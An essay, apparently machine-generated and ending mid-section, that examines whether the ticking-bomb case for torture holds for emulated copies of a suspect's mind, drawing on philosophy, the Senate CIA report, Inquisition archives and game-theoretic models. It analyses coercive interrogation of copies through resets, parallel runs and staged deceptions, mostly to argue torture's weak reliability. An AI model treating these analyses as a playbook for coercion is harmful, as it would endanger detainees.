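# The ticking-bomb argument for torture, applied to copies of a suspect's mind

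## The ticking-bomb argument and the idea of copying a mind

According to the ticking-bomb argument, torture is permissible when it is the only way to get information that will stop an imminent mass killing. The usual example is a captured terrorist who knows where a bomb is and will not talk. The argument concerns interrogational torture, which is used to obtain information rather than to punish, intimidate or extract a confession. Philosophers and lawyers have debated the case for half a century, and nearly all of them assume that the interrogators have one suspect, with one body and one memory, and that whatever they do to him cannot be undone.

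A working brain emulation would change that. An emulation is a computer process that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think, remember and respond as that person would. The police could question an emulation of the suspect and leave the man himself alone, reset the copy to an earlier state whenever a session failed, and run many sessions at once. Nobody can do this today. The literature on torture concerns biological suspects, and very little in print discusses interrogating copies, so anyone applying the argument to them has to extend it step by step.

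### The argument in six premises

Authors word the argument in different ways, but most versions need something like the following:

1. An attack is imminent.
2. The suspect knows how to stop it.
3. Torture will make him say so in time.
4. Nothing less than torture will.
5. The lives saved, or his own guilt, justify the harm to him.
6. Allowing torture here will not spread it to other cases.

If all six hold, the police may torture him.

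*Torture*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a detailed version of the argument. Terrorists have hidden a small nuclear device in London. The police hold the leader of the group and know from intercepted calls and e-mails that the attack is under way. They have no time to evacuate the city and no other sources left, and there is a reasonable chance that he will talk under torture. The police need only a reasonable belief that torture will probably save the lives. This requirement is weaker than premise 3 and much more realistic, because interrogators work with probabilities. If torture has a one-in-five chance of producing the location in time and 100 people are in danger, the expected gain is 20 lives, and a defender of torture has to say whether that is enough to justify it.

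Premise 5 contains two different justifications. One is consequentialist, meaning that it judges an act only by its results, and holds that many deaths outweigh one man's pain. The usual objection is that this permits far too much, since torturing a few innocent people might also save many others. The other justification rests on what the suspect has done. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the leader of the London plot forces the police to choose between two evils, and by keeping silent he is still completing the murder he began. A bystander who happens to know where the bomb is has done neither. Philosophers use the word liability for having lost, through one's own conduct, the right not to be harmed in a certain way for a certain end. Both justifications apply to the leader of the plot, but they need not both apply to a copy of him.

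Premise 6 is included because a single act of torture and a policy of torture raise different questions. The philosophers Tibor Machan and Jeff McMahan have held that torture can be right in an extreme emergency but that the law should still forbid it. The American lawyer Alan Dershowitz instead proposed torture warrants, which are court orders authorising torture in a particular case.

Some critics think torture is wrong in all possible circumstances, so they would reject the conclusion even if every premise were true. The encyclopedia article argues against them that most people accept killing in self-defence, and that killing a person is sometimes worse than torturing them. The philosopher Michael Davis argues on more practical grounds that torture is absolutely wrong for agents like us, because the cases that would justify it do not occur.

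Similar cases do occur on a smaller scale. John Blackler, a former police officer in New South Wales, described a thief who stole a car with a three-year-old asleep on the back seat and then abandoned it in fierce summer heat. The thief denied everything. Officers beat him until he told them where the car was, and they found the child alive but too weak to cry. In Frankfurt in 2002, the police official Wolfgang Daschner ordered a subordinate to threaten a kidnapper with torture, and the kidnapper revealed the location of the boy he had taken. Premise 4 failed because the threat was enough to make him talk. The boy was also already dead, though the police had believed they could still save him. The Frankfurt case is a warning about how easily people under pressure can believe false premises.

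### From Bentham to September 2001

The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham gave an early form of the argument, without a bomb, in an 1804 essay, *Means of extraction for extraordinary occasions*. He imagines a hundred innocent people suffering illegal violence as severe as torture, and a criminal who knows where this is happening but refuses to tell. Bentham asks whether anyone should scruple to apply "equal or superior torture" to the criminal. Comparing the torture of a hundred people with the torture of one makes the choice seem easy. He also sets a low standard of proof, requiring only enough suspicion to justify an arrest for felony. In a 1973 article discussing Bentham's views, W. L. and P. E. Twining set a higher standard, requiring evidence about the suspect's knowledge that would be good enough to convict him of an offence.

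The ticking bomb entered the argument during the Algerian war of 1954 to 1962, in which the French army tortured prisoners on a large scale. Jean Lartéguy's novel *Les Centurions* (1960) made famous the scene in which a hardened terrorist quickly confesses under torture when bombs are about to explode. Premise 3 was true in the novel because Lartéguy wrote it that way. The political scientist Darius Rejali has suggested that the prospect of sudden mass death gave French liberals a reason for torture that they could accept.

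Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, brought a similar case into academic ethics in 1973. In his version, a politician orders the torture of a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city. Walzer used the case, one of the best-known versions of the story, to explore what philosophers call dirty hands, the idea that a person in office can do the right thing and still do something wrong, and ought to feel guilty about it.

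The argument returned to public debate after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Dershowitz made his proposal in this period, and in 2002 the US Justice Department issued the Bybee memorandum, an opinion on what counts as torture. The same year, the federal judge Richard Posner wrote that if only torture could prevent a nuclear explosion in Times Square, the authorities should use it, and that nobody who doubted this should hold a position of responsibility.

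### Emulation, copies, runs and resets

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a diary to explain the difference between emulation and simulation. A program trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. Such a program is a simulation, because it matches the writer's outputs without reproducing their causes. An emulation also reproduces the causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, so it would either find the memory or report that there is none. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons, who led the project, describes emulation as "replicating the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior". The difference matters a great deal to an interrogator,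 because a simulation of the suspect might name a plausible street without giving the police any reason to think that the bomb was there.

To build an emulation, scientists have to record the activity of the living brain, map its structure down to the connections between nerve cells, and then fit a computer model to both sets of data. At present the mapping destroys the brain, so it would kill the suspect. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under a microscope.

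No one has emulated a human brain, and no one is close. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest volume of human brain mapped at the level of single connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and that people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 nerve cells. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced that the company Eon Systems had joined a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, but conceded that the model could not form long-term memories. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body software already included the walking and grooming, and that the brain model only switched them on. In November 2026 a Stanford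 initiative was still planning five years of data collection for a "digital twin" of the human brain, and its feasibility was in doubt, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024, and the median respondent gave even odds of a human emulation by about 2125 and a 10 per cent chance by 2075. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) asked a related question of 22 people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. On average, they gave a 62 per cent chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, though McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues expect people in that field to be more optimistic than other scientists.

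A copy is an emulation started from the scan of a suspect, and the original is the biological suspect whose brain was scanned. The two share a history only up to the scan. These terms leave open whether they are the same person and whether deleting a copy is a death. Even people who hope to survive through emulation disagree about identity. In the survey by McKenzie and colleagues, 73 per cent at least leaned towards the view that emulation would be genuine revival, and 23 per cent leaned against it. Supporters of emulation also disagree about deletion. Some hold that every branch, or separately running version, immediately becomes a distinct person whose termination is a death. Others locate identity mainly in memory and think that deleting a branch may be acceptable in some contexts, as long as the memories persist.

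A copy is useful to the police only if it remembers what the suspect knew. Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a median estimate of 40 per cent that an emulation built from an animal's preserved brain could, in theory, reproduce its long-term memory behaviour. The estimate rose to 62 per cent if scientists had also recorded the same animal's brain cells at work. Recent memories may be harder to reproduce, because long-term memory seems to rest on stable physical structure, while short-term memory depends more on ongoing activity, which a static scan does not capture. The copy might lack a location that the suspect heard a minute before the scan.

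A run is a period when a copy is active. It starts from a saved state and ends when the copy is paused, reset or deleted. A paused copy can continue where it stopped. A reset returns the copy to an earlier saved state, so it remembers nothing of the run that just ended. Suppose an interrogator poses as the suspect's lawyer, and the copy realizes he is lying because he gets a cousin's name wrong. The technicians can reset the copy, and the interrogator can try again with the right name. He can do this two hundred times, learning a little on each attempt, while the copy remembers none of the earlier ones.

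The closest published statement of the idea is in *What are the ethical challenges related to whole brain emulation?*, a short introductory text. According to the text, unless some cryptographic safeguard prevents it, whoever runs an emulation controls its surroundings and can return it to any earlier state. This makes interrogation and torture possible in a new and powerful form. It also says that a fast emulation could live through hundreds of years in minutes or hours with nobody checking on its wellbeing. To fit even one century, about 876,600 hours, into an hour, a copy would have to run almost 900,000 times faster than a biological brain. Today's computers struggle to simulate a mammal's brain even at normal speed and with simplified nerve cells. But much smaller speedups would be useful to the police. At a hundred times normal speed, they would get about four days with the copy in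 one hour.

### A test case and three uses of a copy

Suppose a bomb will explode within hours and kill 100 people, the same number as Bentham's innocents. The police have arrested a man who knows where it is but says nothing. They also have a scan of his brain, taken after he learned the location, using some future method that left him unharmed. From the scan they can start a copy, speed it up, duplicate it and reset it as often as they like. Suppose also that the copies are conscious and feel pain as the man would. Much of the moral case against hurting a copy depends on this large assumption, but whether a copy would give accurate information does not.

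The police might simply question the copy. They could reason with it, offer it a deal or deceive it about where it is, and reset it after each failure. None of this involves extreme suffering, so it falls outside the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of torture as the intentional infliction of extreme physical suffering on a non-consenting, defenceless person, which substantially curtails the person's autonomy and in general aims to break the person's will. The police may still wrong the copy by lying to it or by deleting it at the end. Questioning a copy matters to the ticking-bomb argument mainly because of premise 4, since it is one more method the police could try before torturing anyone.

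They might instead hurt the copy to make it talk. This is interrogational torture with a new victim, and a conscious copy would fit most of the definition. It has not consented, and it is defenceless because its captors control everything it sees and feels and can undo whatever it does. The word "physical" is harder to apply, because a copy has no body. But the encyclopedia article allows that some purely mental suffering, such as the terror of a mock execution, may count as torture. If so, it would be odd to exclude an agony that feels to the copy exactly like a burn. The six premises also need rewording, since "the suspect" no longer picks out one individual. The original planted the bomb but the copy is in pain, so premise 5 has to justify harming the copy by what the original did.

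The police might instead hurt the copy while the original watches on a screen, to make the original talk. Davis discusses a similar case in which captors give a prisoner's friend electric shocks so that the prisoner, unharmed in the next room, will give up information. Davis denies that the prisoner is a victim of torture. The encyclopedia article supports this by arguing that if the captors only pretended to shock the friend, the prisoner would suffer just as much, yet nobody would have been tortured. His suffering therefore isn't torture when the shocks are real either. By this reasoning, the copy is the victim of torture and the original is only a witness to it.

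The article makes a possible exception for very close ties, such as those between a parent and a child, but it is unclear how that exception applies to a suspect and his copy. One suspect might feel that he was watching himself, while another might see the figure on the screen as software with his face, in which case the method would give the police no leverage over him. The police could also fake the torture by showing the original a fabricated recording without ever starting a copy, and he would have no way to tell the difference. If copies are not conscious, even a session that the police believed was real would amount to the same pretence, and it could hurt only the man watching.

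## Would pain make a copy tell the truth?

Premise 2 is that the suspect knows how to stop the attack, and premise 3 is that torture will make him reveal it in time. Nobody has tortured an emulation, so all the evidence on these premises comes from human prisoners. Much of it should carry over, since an accurate emulation would respond to pain roughly as the suspect would. But captors can pause, reset and duplicate a copy, unlike a human prisoner, and these differences do not always help them.

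### What torture has produced

The fullest record of a recent interrogation programme is of the one run by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) after September 2001. The agency held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and used "enhanced interrogation techniques" on some of them, including waterboarding, slamming them against walls and keeping them awake for up to 180 hours. Senate Intelligence Committee staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA material and the cases of all 119 known detainees for the *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). They did not interview CIA officials, because a criminal investigation was under way, but they could use interviews by the agency's inspector general.

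The committee concluded that the techniques were not an effective way to get accurate information. Of the 39 detainees known to have gone through them, seven gave no intelligence while in CIA custody. Others made things up, sometimes about the threats the CIA cared about most. The committee also checked 20 of the successes the agency had cited most often. Some had no connection to anything a detainee said during or after the techniques. In the rest, the CIA already had the information from another source, or the detainee had given it before the techniques began.

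The other 32 of the 39 cases were not necessarily successes. Interrogators usually started the techniques as soon as a detainee arrived, so it is hard to know what he would have said without them. In a June 2013 reply, released under freedom-of-information law (CIA, 2025), the agency's director John Brennan denied that the programme had produced no unique intelligence that stopped plots or saved lives. But he wrote that it "will forever remain unknowable" whether interrogators could have got the same intelligence by other means. His reviewers criticised the committee for relying on documents alone. Brennan also admitted that the agency had never carried out a comprehensive, independent analysis of whether the techniques worked.

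Republican members of the committee published a dissent of more than 100 pages, according to Time. They endorsed Brennan's description of the study as a "prosecutor's brief" (MPR News, *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program*, 2014). The alleged bias matters less for the findings on the 20 successes, because these were the CIA's own favourite examples and dated cables can show who knew what first. But the study can't be used to estimate how often torture works.

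*Toward a Science of Torture?*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that a rigorous comparison of interrogation with and without torture is impossible and that attempting one would be plainly unethical. The nearest substitute is research on much milder pressure. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 29 laboratory studies, most of them on American college students, in which the researchers knew who had really broken the rules. Accusatorial questioning, in which the interviewer presumes guilt and pushes for a confession, multiplied the odds of a false confession by about four compared with interviews that aimed to gather information. It did not produce more true confessions, and may have produced fewer. These studies did not test severe pain or suspects hiding a bomb, but if accusatorial questioning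 is enough to make innocent people confess, severe pain presumably gives them a stronger reason to do so.

Pain may also damage the memory that the interrogator is after. *Does Torture Work?* (Dunning, 2026) summarises a 2015 book in which the neuroscientist Shane O'Mara reviewed the biomedical literature and concluded that torture blurs memories, breaks them down and often replaces them with false ones. At least five CIA detainees had disturbing hallucinations during long sleep deprivation. A prisoner in that state may want to tell the truth and be unable to. This is good evidence that prolonged torture harms recall, but it is less clear that a few hours of torture would make a man forget one address.

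Dunning also recounts the case of Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, who claimed under torture that Iraq had links to al-Qaeda. The claim was false, but the US government used it to argue for the 2003 invasion. Dunning's overview appeared in July 2026, and the newest research in its reading list dates from 2024, so recent work has not changed the conclusions much.

The best evidence that torture can produce true information comes from the Spanish Inquisition, about four centuries ago. The political scientist Ron Hassner studied its archives, and *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), a blog post about his work, describes a manuscript that records 1,046 cases from the tribunal at Toledo between 1575 and 1610. The inquisitors tortured 123 of these suspects, and 29 per cent of them confessed. Every confession agreed closely enough with what the court already knew to bring a conviction.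 Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020) quotes a further finding that witnesses in the torture chamber and witnesses who had not been tortured gave matching accounts of collaborators, places and events.

The inquisitors spent months or years building a case before they tortured anyone, which no police force with a few hours left could do. They knew that leading questions produce the answers the questioner wants, so they usually asked none and just told the suspect to tell the truth. They used torture to confirm what other people had already told them, because they thought new information obtained by torture was unreliable. The Toledo confessions also don't prove that torture produced accurate answers, since a court that tests a confession against its own file will accept a false one if the file contains the same error.

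Hassner writes in *Intelligence and Interrogation*, a page of notes on his publications, that torture has at times forced people to reveal crucial truths, but that it is slow, gives fragmentary information even in the best conditions, and has never located a ticking bomb. Soyer (2017), a historian who studied the tribunals of both Spain and Portugal, is more negative and finds far more evidence that torture was counterproductive. On either reading, premise 3 fails mostly because it includes the words "in time".

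### Why a suspect might not believe the offer

According to *The economics of torture (updated)* (2009), the economist Roger Koppl argued in 2005 that torture yields reliable information only if interrogators can recognise the truth when they hear it and can credibly promise to stop once they have it. In *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, Baliga and Ely (2016) modelled the second condition mathematically and added that interrogators also struggle to threaten a suspect who seems to know nothing.

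In the model, each session of torture lowers the suspect's payoff by Δ and the police's payoff by c. The police's loss may be moral revulsion, the risk of prosecution or time they could have spent on somebody else. If the suspect reveals a quantity z of information and suffers for τ sessions, his payoff is −z − Δτ and the police's is z − cτ. The police do not know whether he has any information, and they start with a probability μ that he does.

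Suppose first that the police could commit to a plan. They would tell the suspect to reveal a quantity y of information or suffer for y/Δ sessions, after which they would stop whatever happened. An informed suspect would lose nothing by talking, so he would talk. The police would have to carry out the threat against anyone who knew nothing, so the plan would be worthwhile for them only if μΔ is at least (1 − μ)c.

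Without a binding plan, the police can't credibly promise to stop if the suspect talks or threaten to continue if he doesn't. Giving up one fact shows that he knows something, which gives them good reason to demand more. If he stays silent, they begin to think that they have the wrong man. Suppose they are 75 per cent sure that he knows something, and that an informed suspect has a two-in-three chance of talking in the first session. After a silent first session, they should be only 50 per cent sure. Further silence lowers the figure again, until they no longer have enough reason to hold another session. A suspect who understands this can try to stay silent until they stop.

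Baliga and Ely prove that the number of sessions before a first confession cannot exceed the largest k for which

(1 − μ) × [c/(Δ + c) + c/(2Δ + c) + … + c/(kΔ + c)] ≤ μ.

The formula does not depend on how much information the suspect holds. If a session is as bad for the police as it is for him, they can credibly threaten at most two sessions when they are 50 per cent sure he has information, and at most 29 when they are 75 per cent sure. The cap rises steeply as c falls. If the police can reconsider more often, the maximum number of sessions stays the same but each session is shorter. Shortening sessions from an hour to a minute, for example, cuts the maximum from 29 hours of torture to 29 minutes. In the limit where they can reconsider at any moment, torture is worth nothing to them.

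In the model, the most that torture can achieve is lower when the police know the date of the attack than when it could come at any time, even though the ticking bomb is supposed to be the best case for torture. A known deadline does help the police in one way. A suspect who talks just before the explosion knows that they have hardly any time left to demand more, so the deadline partly replaces a promise not to, and the police can count on getting at least a little information. But they have to wait until near the end to use this advantage, which limits how much they can extract.

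Part of a bomb's location may be useless to the police. Baliga and Ely use the example of a combination that defuses the bomb only when the police have every digit. In the last session, the suspect can either give up the whole secret or endure the session. If keeping the secret matters more to him than avoiding that session, he stays silent. Police who foresee this have no reason to hold the last session, so the one before it becomes the last. The same reasoning then rules out each earlier session, back to the first.

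After the police beat him, John Blackler's car thief told them where he had left the child. But he had little to gain from keeping that secret. A man who has decided to kill 100 people presumably cares much more about keeping his, so the thief's case is not a counterexample.

A person in agony may not reason like this. *Torture Is Not a Game*, a critique of an earlier model of this kind, argues that treating torture mainly as a strategic contest between two players misdescribes it and invites officials to use the models to perfect torture. Still, some of the people involved do seem to have thought strategically. Baliga and Ely quote an al-Qaeda manual warning prisoners that giving a little information brings more torture, and a CIA manual advising interrogators to ease the pressure after a confession so that the relief looks like a reward for honesty.

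### What a reset does to the bargain

A copy that knows it is a copy has no good reason to believe that talking will end the pain. If it names the site, the police learn that the scan contains what they want. They can save the copy in that state and restart it tomorrow to ask about the bomb-maker, the money and the next attack. They can also return it to a point before it talked and see what else it might say, and it would not remember having kept its side of the bargain. If it is one of fifty copies running at once, its answer does nothing for the other forty-nine unless the police choose to stop them.

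Whether pain would make a copy tell the truth depends partly on whose pain the copy worries about. A copy that thinks of later runs as other people might talk if it trusts the police to shorten its own run in return. If it expects to live through the later runs itself, it gains very little by talking.

Rules limiting torture may not help. The Inquisition's guidelines allowed only one session per person, but inquisitors who wanted a second or third could call it a continuation of the first, as the writer Cullen Murphy explained in an interview with KALW (2012). With a copy, the police would not need to redefine anything, because each run after a reset is the first that the copy remembers.

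Technicians could try to guarantee an end to the pain by writing a program that stops it and destroys the scan as soon as the police find the bomb. Baliga and Ely consider a human version of this idea, in which the police hand the suspect to a specialist who enjoys torture. The specialist would carry out threats against silent suspects, but nobody could rely on him to stop, and his superiors could always step in and dismiss him. A program would not enjoy torture, but the copy cannot inspect it. Everything the copy sees comes from its captors, and they could show it the same reassuring evidence if they were lying.

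Threatening a silent copy, on the other hand, gets easier. Police who think of it as software will give little weight to its pain, so c falls. If they are 50 per cent sure that it knows something, cutting c from Δ to a tenth of Δ raises the cap in Baliga and Ely's formula from two sessions to more than 14,000. If the copy is conscious, the police are making a serious moral mistake, but their threat is still credible. Running the copy faster also strengthens the threat. In the model, torture has value only because each session runs for a while before the police can reconsider, and a copy running at a hundred times normal speed is in pain for an hour and forty minutes while an operator takes one minute to decide.

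So the copy has good reason to believe the threat but almost none to believe the promise. Whether or not it knows anything, it will want to say whatever might bring a pause. In Baliga and Ely's model, a false answer is no worse for the police than silence because they can check it. But when only a few hours are left, a false answer can be much worse, because it can send the only bomb squad to the wrong place.

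The one advantage that a deadline gives a suspect is also smaller for a copy. The copy has no clock except the one the police show it. Even if it trusts that clock, a copy that runs faster than a human brain could go through days of questioning in the last hour before the explosion.

The police could avoid part of this by never telling the copy that it is a copy. If it believes it is the man in the cell, the commitment problem is no worse than it would be with an ordinary suspect. That might work if the suspect did not know about the scan. But if the police routinely scanned suspects, anyone who woke up in an interrogation room would have reason to wonder whether they were a copy.

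Repeated runs can also mislead the police, whatever the copy believes. If a copy that knows nothing invents a site in one run out of twenty, independently from run to run, the chance that it names at least one site over 50 runs is about 92 per cent. An interrogator who keeps resetting the copy until it names a site will therefore probably get one even if the suspect is ignorant. He would have to count the runs that produced no site as evidence too, and he may not do so in a hurry.

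### When two copies agree

The police could run several copies separately and compare their answers. Detectives do this with witnesses, and the inquisitors did it with members of the same network. Whether it works for copies depends on why they give wrong answers.

Suppose each of two copies names the true site with probability 0.5. When a copy is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of ten false sites, so it names each one with probability 0.05. If the copies make their errors independently, both name the true site with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both name the same false site with probability 10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.025. They therefore agree 27.5 per cent of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.25/0.275, or about 91 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for one copy alone. If a third independent copy names the same site, the chance rises to about 99 per cent.

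Now suppose the copies share their errors, so that whenever one is wrong, the other names the same wrong site. They always agree and are right half the time, so the police learn nothing more by questioning the second copy.

Real copies would probably fall somewhere in between. In a simple model of this, the second copy sometimes repeats the first one's answer, right or wrong, and otherwise answers independently.

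| How often the second copy repeats the first | Chance that an agreed site is the true one |
|---|---|
| Never | 91% |
| 10% of the time | 79% |
| 20% of the time | 71% |
| 50% of the time | 59% |
| Always | 50% |

If the copies repeat each other's errors even a little, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and there are strong reasons to expect more than a little repetition. Both copies come from one scan. If an accomplice lied to the suspect about where he had put the bomb, both copies believe the lie. If someone moved the bomb after the scan, both have the same outdated information. The witnesses in Hassner's archives were different people with different memories, so their agreement was evidence that their statements were true, but agreement between two copies is closer to one witness giving the same statement twice.

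The calculation also assumes that false answers spread evenly over ten sites. A trained terrorist may have prepared a cover story, with one warehouse to name if the pain becomes too much. Each copy would then name the true site half the time and that warehouse the other half. Two independent copies would agree on the true site 25 per cent of the time and on the warehouse 25 per cent of the time, so an answer they agreed on would have a 50 per cent chance of being true, the same as an answer from one copy.

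### More time, varied questions and checks

Copies would still remove some of the worst obstacles that interrogators have faced, most obviously the lack of time. To fit the year an inquisitor might spend on a suspect into five hours, the police would have to run a copy at about 1,750 times normal speed. Even a hundredfold speed-up would give them almost three weeks. At that speed, a question that takes ten seconds to ask would last nearly 17 minutes for the copy, so a program or another emulation would have to do the questioning rather than a person. But much of what the inquisitors waited for was evidence from other people, and speeding up a copy would not make that evidence arrive sooner.

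Varied questioning could make the copies' errors less alike. One interrogator might ask for the address, another for the route there and a third for the name of whoever rented the building. A liar who invents an address has to invent the other details too, and separate copies are unlikely to invent details that match unless the suspect rehearsed them before the scan. Comparing the answers would therefore expose an improvised lie, but not a rehearsed one or an honest mistake.

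A reset also removes some of the harm that O'Mara describes, since each run can begin with the copy rested and its memory intact. But it removes the exhaustion and despair that torturers normally rely on to break a person down. The police could save a worn-down copy and start every run from there, but its memory would already be damaged.

The police gain the most from being able to check each answer by searching the address the copy gives. Suppose they have five hours and each search takes one hour. If every new address has an independent 50 per cent chance of being right, they have about a 97 per cent chance of finding the bomb within five searches. After each failure they can reset the copy and question it again, knowing that the last address was wrong, while the copy doesn't remember giving it. But if all the copies hold the same false belief, the police will probably just get a different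 wrong address each time.

According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, CIA officers repeatedly judged that the best way to get intelligence from detainees was to confront them with what the agency already knew. Copies would suit this method because interrogators could use the answers from one run in the next. The method does not require hurting anyone, and neither does running copies faster, varying the questions or carrying out searches, so it is harder to credit pain with any improvement these bring.

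The police could even use copies to find out what Brennan called unknowable. In a talk published in the Carnegie Council's *Torture and Democracy* (2008), Darius Rejali said that the point is "works better than what?", not that torture never works. The police could start two runs from the same saved state, hurt one copy and not the other, and ask both for a fact that they had already confirmed. By repeating this with many pairs, they would learn whether pain made this suspect more truthful. Nobody can do this with a human prisoner, who cannot return to the state he was in before the first session. If copies are conscious, however, the experiment itself involves torturing people, and the objection in *Toward a Science of Torture?* applies in full.

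### When the emulation is wrong

All of this assumes that the copy remembers what the suspect knew. Premise 2 requires only that a human suspect knows the site, but for a copy it also requires that the memory survived the scan and the modelling. The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues were far from sure that memories would survive, even in animals. Suppose the police are 90 per cent sure that the suspect knew the site and 60 per cent sure that the emulation preserved the memory. They should then be only 54 per cent sure that the copy knows. If an informed copy in pain names the true site half the time, a single run has a 27 per cent chance of revealing it, compared with 45 per cent for a suspect who responded to pain in the same way.

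The lower figure also weakens the threat. If a session is as bad for the police as for the person they are hurting, the maximum number of sessions in Baliga and Ely's formula falls from more than 12,000 at 90 per cent to three at 54 per cent. Silence is harder to interpret, because a copy that refuses to talk may look the same as one with a gap in its memory. More pain cannot recover a missing memory, but it can push the copy to guess a likely street. If the emulation reproduces the human habit of mistaking guesses for memories, the copy may sincerely believe its answer.

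Comparing copies does not reveal this kind of error, since every copy from the same faulty emulation has it. The police would do better to compare two emulations made from separate scans, ideally by teams using different methods, though few would have both ready in time. They could also test a copy with questions whose answers they already knew, such as the door code of a flat they had raided or what the suspect ate on the day of his arrest. They would have to choose facts he learned at about the same time as the secret, since recent memories may be the hardest to reproduce.

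## Would torture still be needed if the suspect's mind could be copied?

Premise 4 is that nothing less than torture will make the suspect talk in time. This can sound plausible for an ordinary prisoner, because the police have one man, a few hours and few methods to try. They would have more options with a copy. They could search the scan for the memory, put the copy in a setting where it has no reason to keep the secret, interview it patiently as often as they like, or offer it a deal. Premise 4 is true only if all of these would fail.

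### Searching the scan

If technicians could find the bomb's location in the scan, the police would not have to run a copy, and nobody would suffer. But scientists may learn to emulate a brain long before they can read its memories. They could reproduce what each part does and how the parts connect without knowing which connections store an address, just as someone can copy an encrypted disk without being able to read the files. The police might therefore have a working copy and still have to question it.

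A cruder kind of mind-reading might be possible sooner. Technicians could run the copy, show it a map with half the city shaded, and record whether its brain reacts as if the bomb were in that half. Each correct answer would halve the number of streets to search, so ten would narrow 1,024 streets to one. If each answer has only a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 per cent. Asking each question in three separate runs and taking the majority answer raises that to about 75 per cent, but only if the runs make their errors independently. Copies of the same man may tend to make the same errors.

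Similar methods have a poor record with people. According to the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021), many studies have concluded that lie-detection technology does not detect lies accurately. Technicians working on an emulation would have a much clearer signal because they could record every simulated cell. They could also test the method first on places they knew the suspect had visited. The police should still treat the result as a lead to check.

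### Giving the copy no reason to lie

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an organisation might learn whether it could trust an emulation. It would put copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and observe their software directly, until it clearly understood their loyalties. Every copy starts with the motives of the saved version, so what the tests reveal about one is initially true of the others. Shulman was thinking of emulated workers and officials, but the police could also stage situations for a copy of a suspect.

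For example, the copy might wake in a hospital bed and hear that the bomb failed to explode and the police have already found it. A visitor then asks what went wrong. Or a friend might appear to smuggle the copy out of custody and ask where the bomb is, so that he can move it before the police arrive. The copy doesn't have to believe a promise from its captors in either scene, so the commitment problem that Baliga and Ely describe does not arise.

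The copy might also reveal the bomb's location without stating it. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that often deceives an emulation called Emma into thinking she has escaped into the real world, then watches what she does. A bomber's copy deceived in the same way might avoid one railway station, or phone his sister and tell her to stay at home.

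Research on human suspects gives some reason for caution. According to the 2021 principles, interviewers who present false evidence get incorrect information and more false confessions, and leading questions can contaminate a person's memory. *Effective Interviewing, Not Torture* (Méndez and Barela, July 2026) reports that California's police standards commission issued standards in 2024 for certified interviewing courses that prohibit deception. Much of the worry is about innocent people who confess because a detective has persuaded them that their position is hopeless. This applies less to a copy in a staged scene, because the copy does not know that anyone is interrogating it and the police can check an address by going there. The warning about leading questions still applies. If the false friend asks whether the bomb is still at the docks, a copy with a hazy memory may agree.

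In "White Christmas", a 2014 special of the British television series *Black Mirror* written by Charlie Brooker, the police use a trick of this kind on a copy of a suspect. The suspect, Joe, is sitting in a police cell and refusing to talk. His copy is in a simulation of a hut in a snowy wilderness with Matt, who is working for the police in return for his own release. As far as Joe's copy knows, the two men have lived there for five years and have hardly spoken. On Christmas Day Matt starts to talk about his past, including a job in which he trained digital copies of people to run their owners' homes. When one copy refused, he made her live through six months alone with nothing to do, which took him only moments, and she came out desperate for work. Joe's copy eventually tells his own story. He had believed that his former girlfriend's daughter was his child. When he found out that she was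 not, he killed the girl's grandfather, and the girl died in the snow.

Nobody burns or beats Joe's copy, but the method still causes some pain because it relies on isolation as well as the lie. The six months of isolation that Matt imposed on the other copy were plainly coercive. Melzer and Barela, in *The Méndez Principles*, warn about crossing the line into psychological torture, and police who kept a copy in solitude for years before questioning it would probably cross that line. The plot works partly because Brooker wrote Joe as a guilty man who wants to tell somebody, much as Lartéguy wrote a terrorist who talks quickly. A bomber who is proud of his plan may feel no need to confess, though he might boast about it to a friend.

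### Interviewing the same man a hundred times

The police could also interview the copy well instead of torturing it. The 2021 Méndez Principles, named after former UN special rapporteur on torture Juan Méndez, recommend that interviewers build rapport by listening, showing real empathy and leaving the suspect free to decide what to say.

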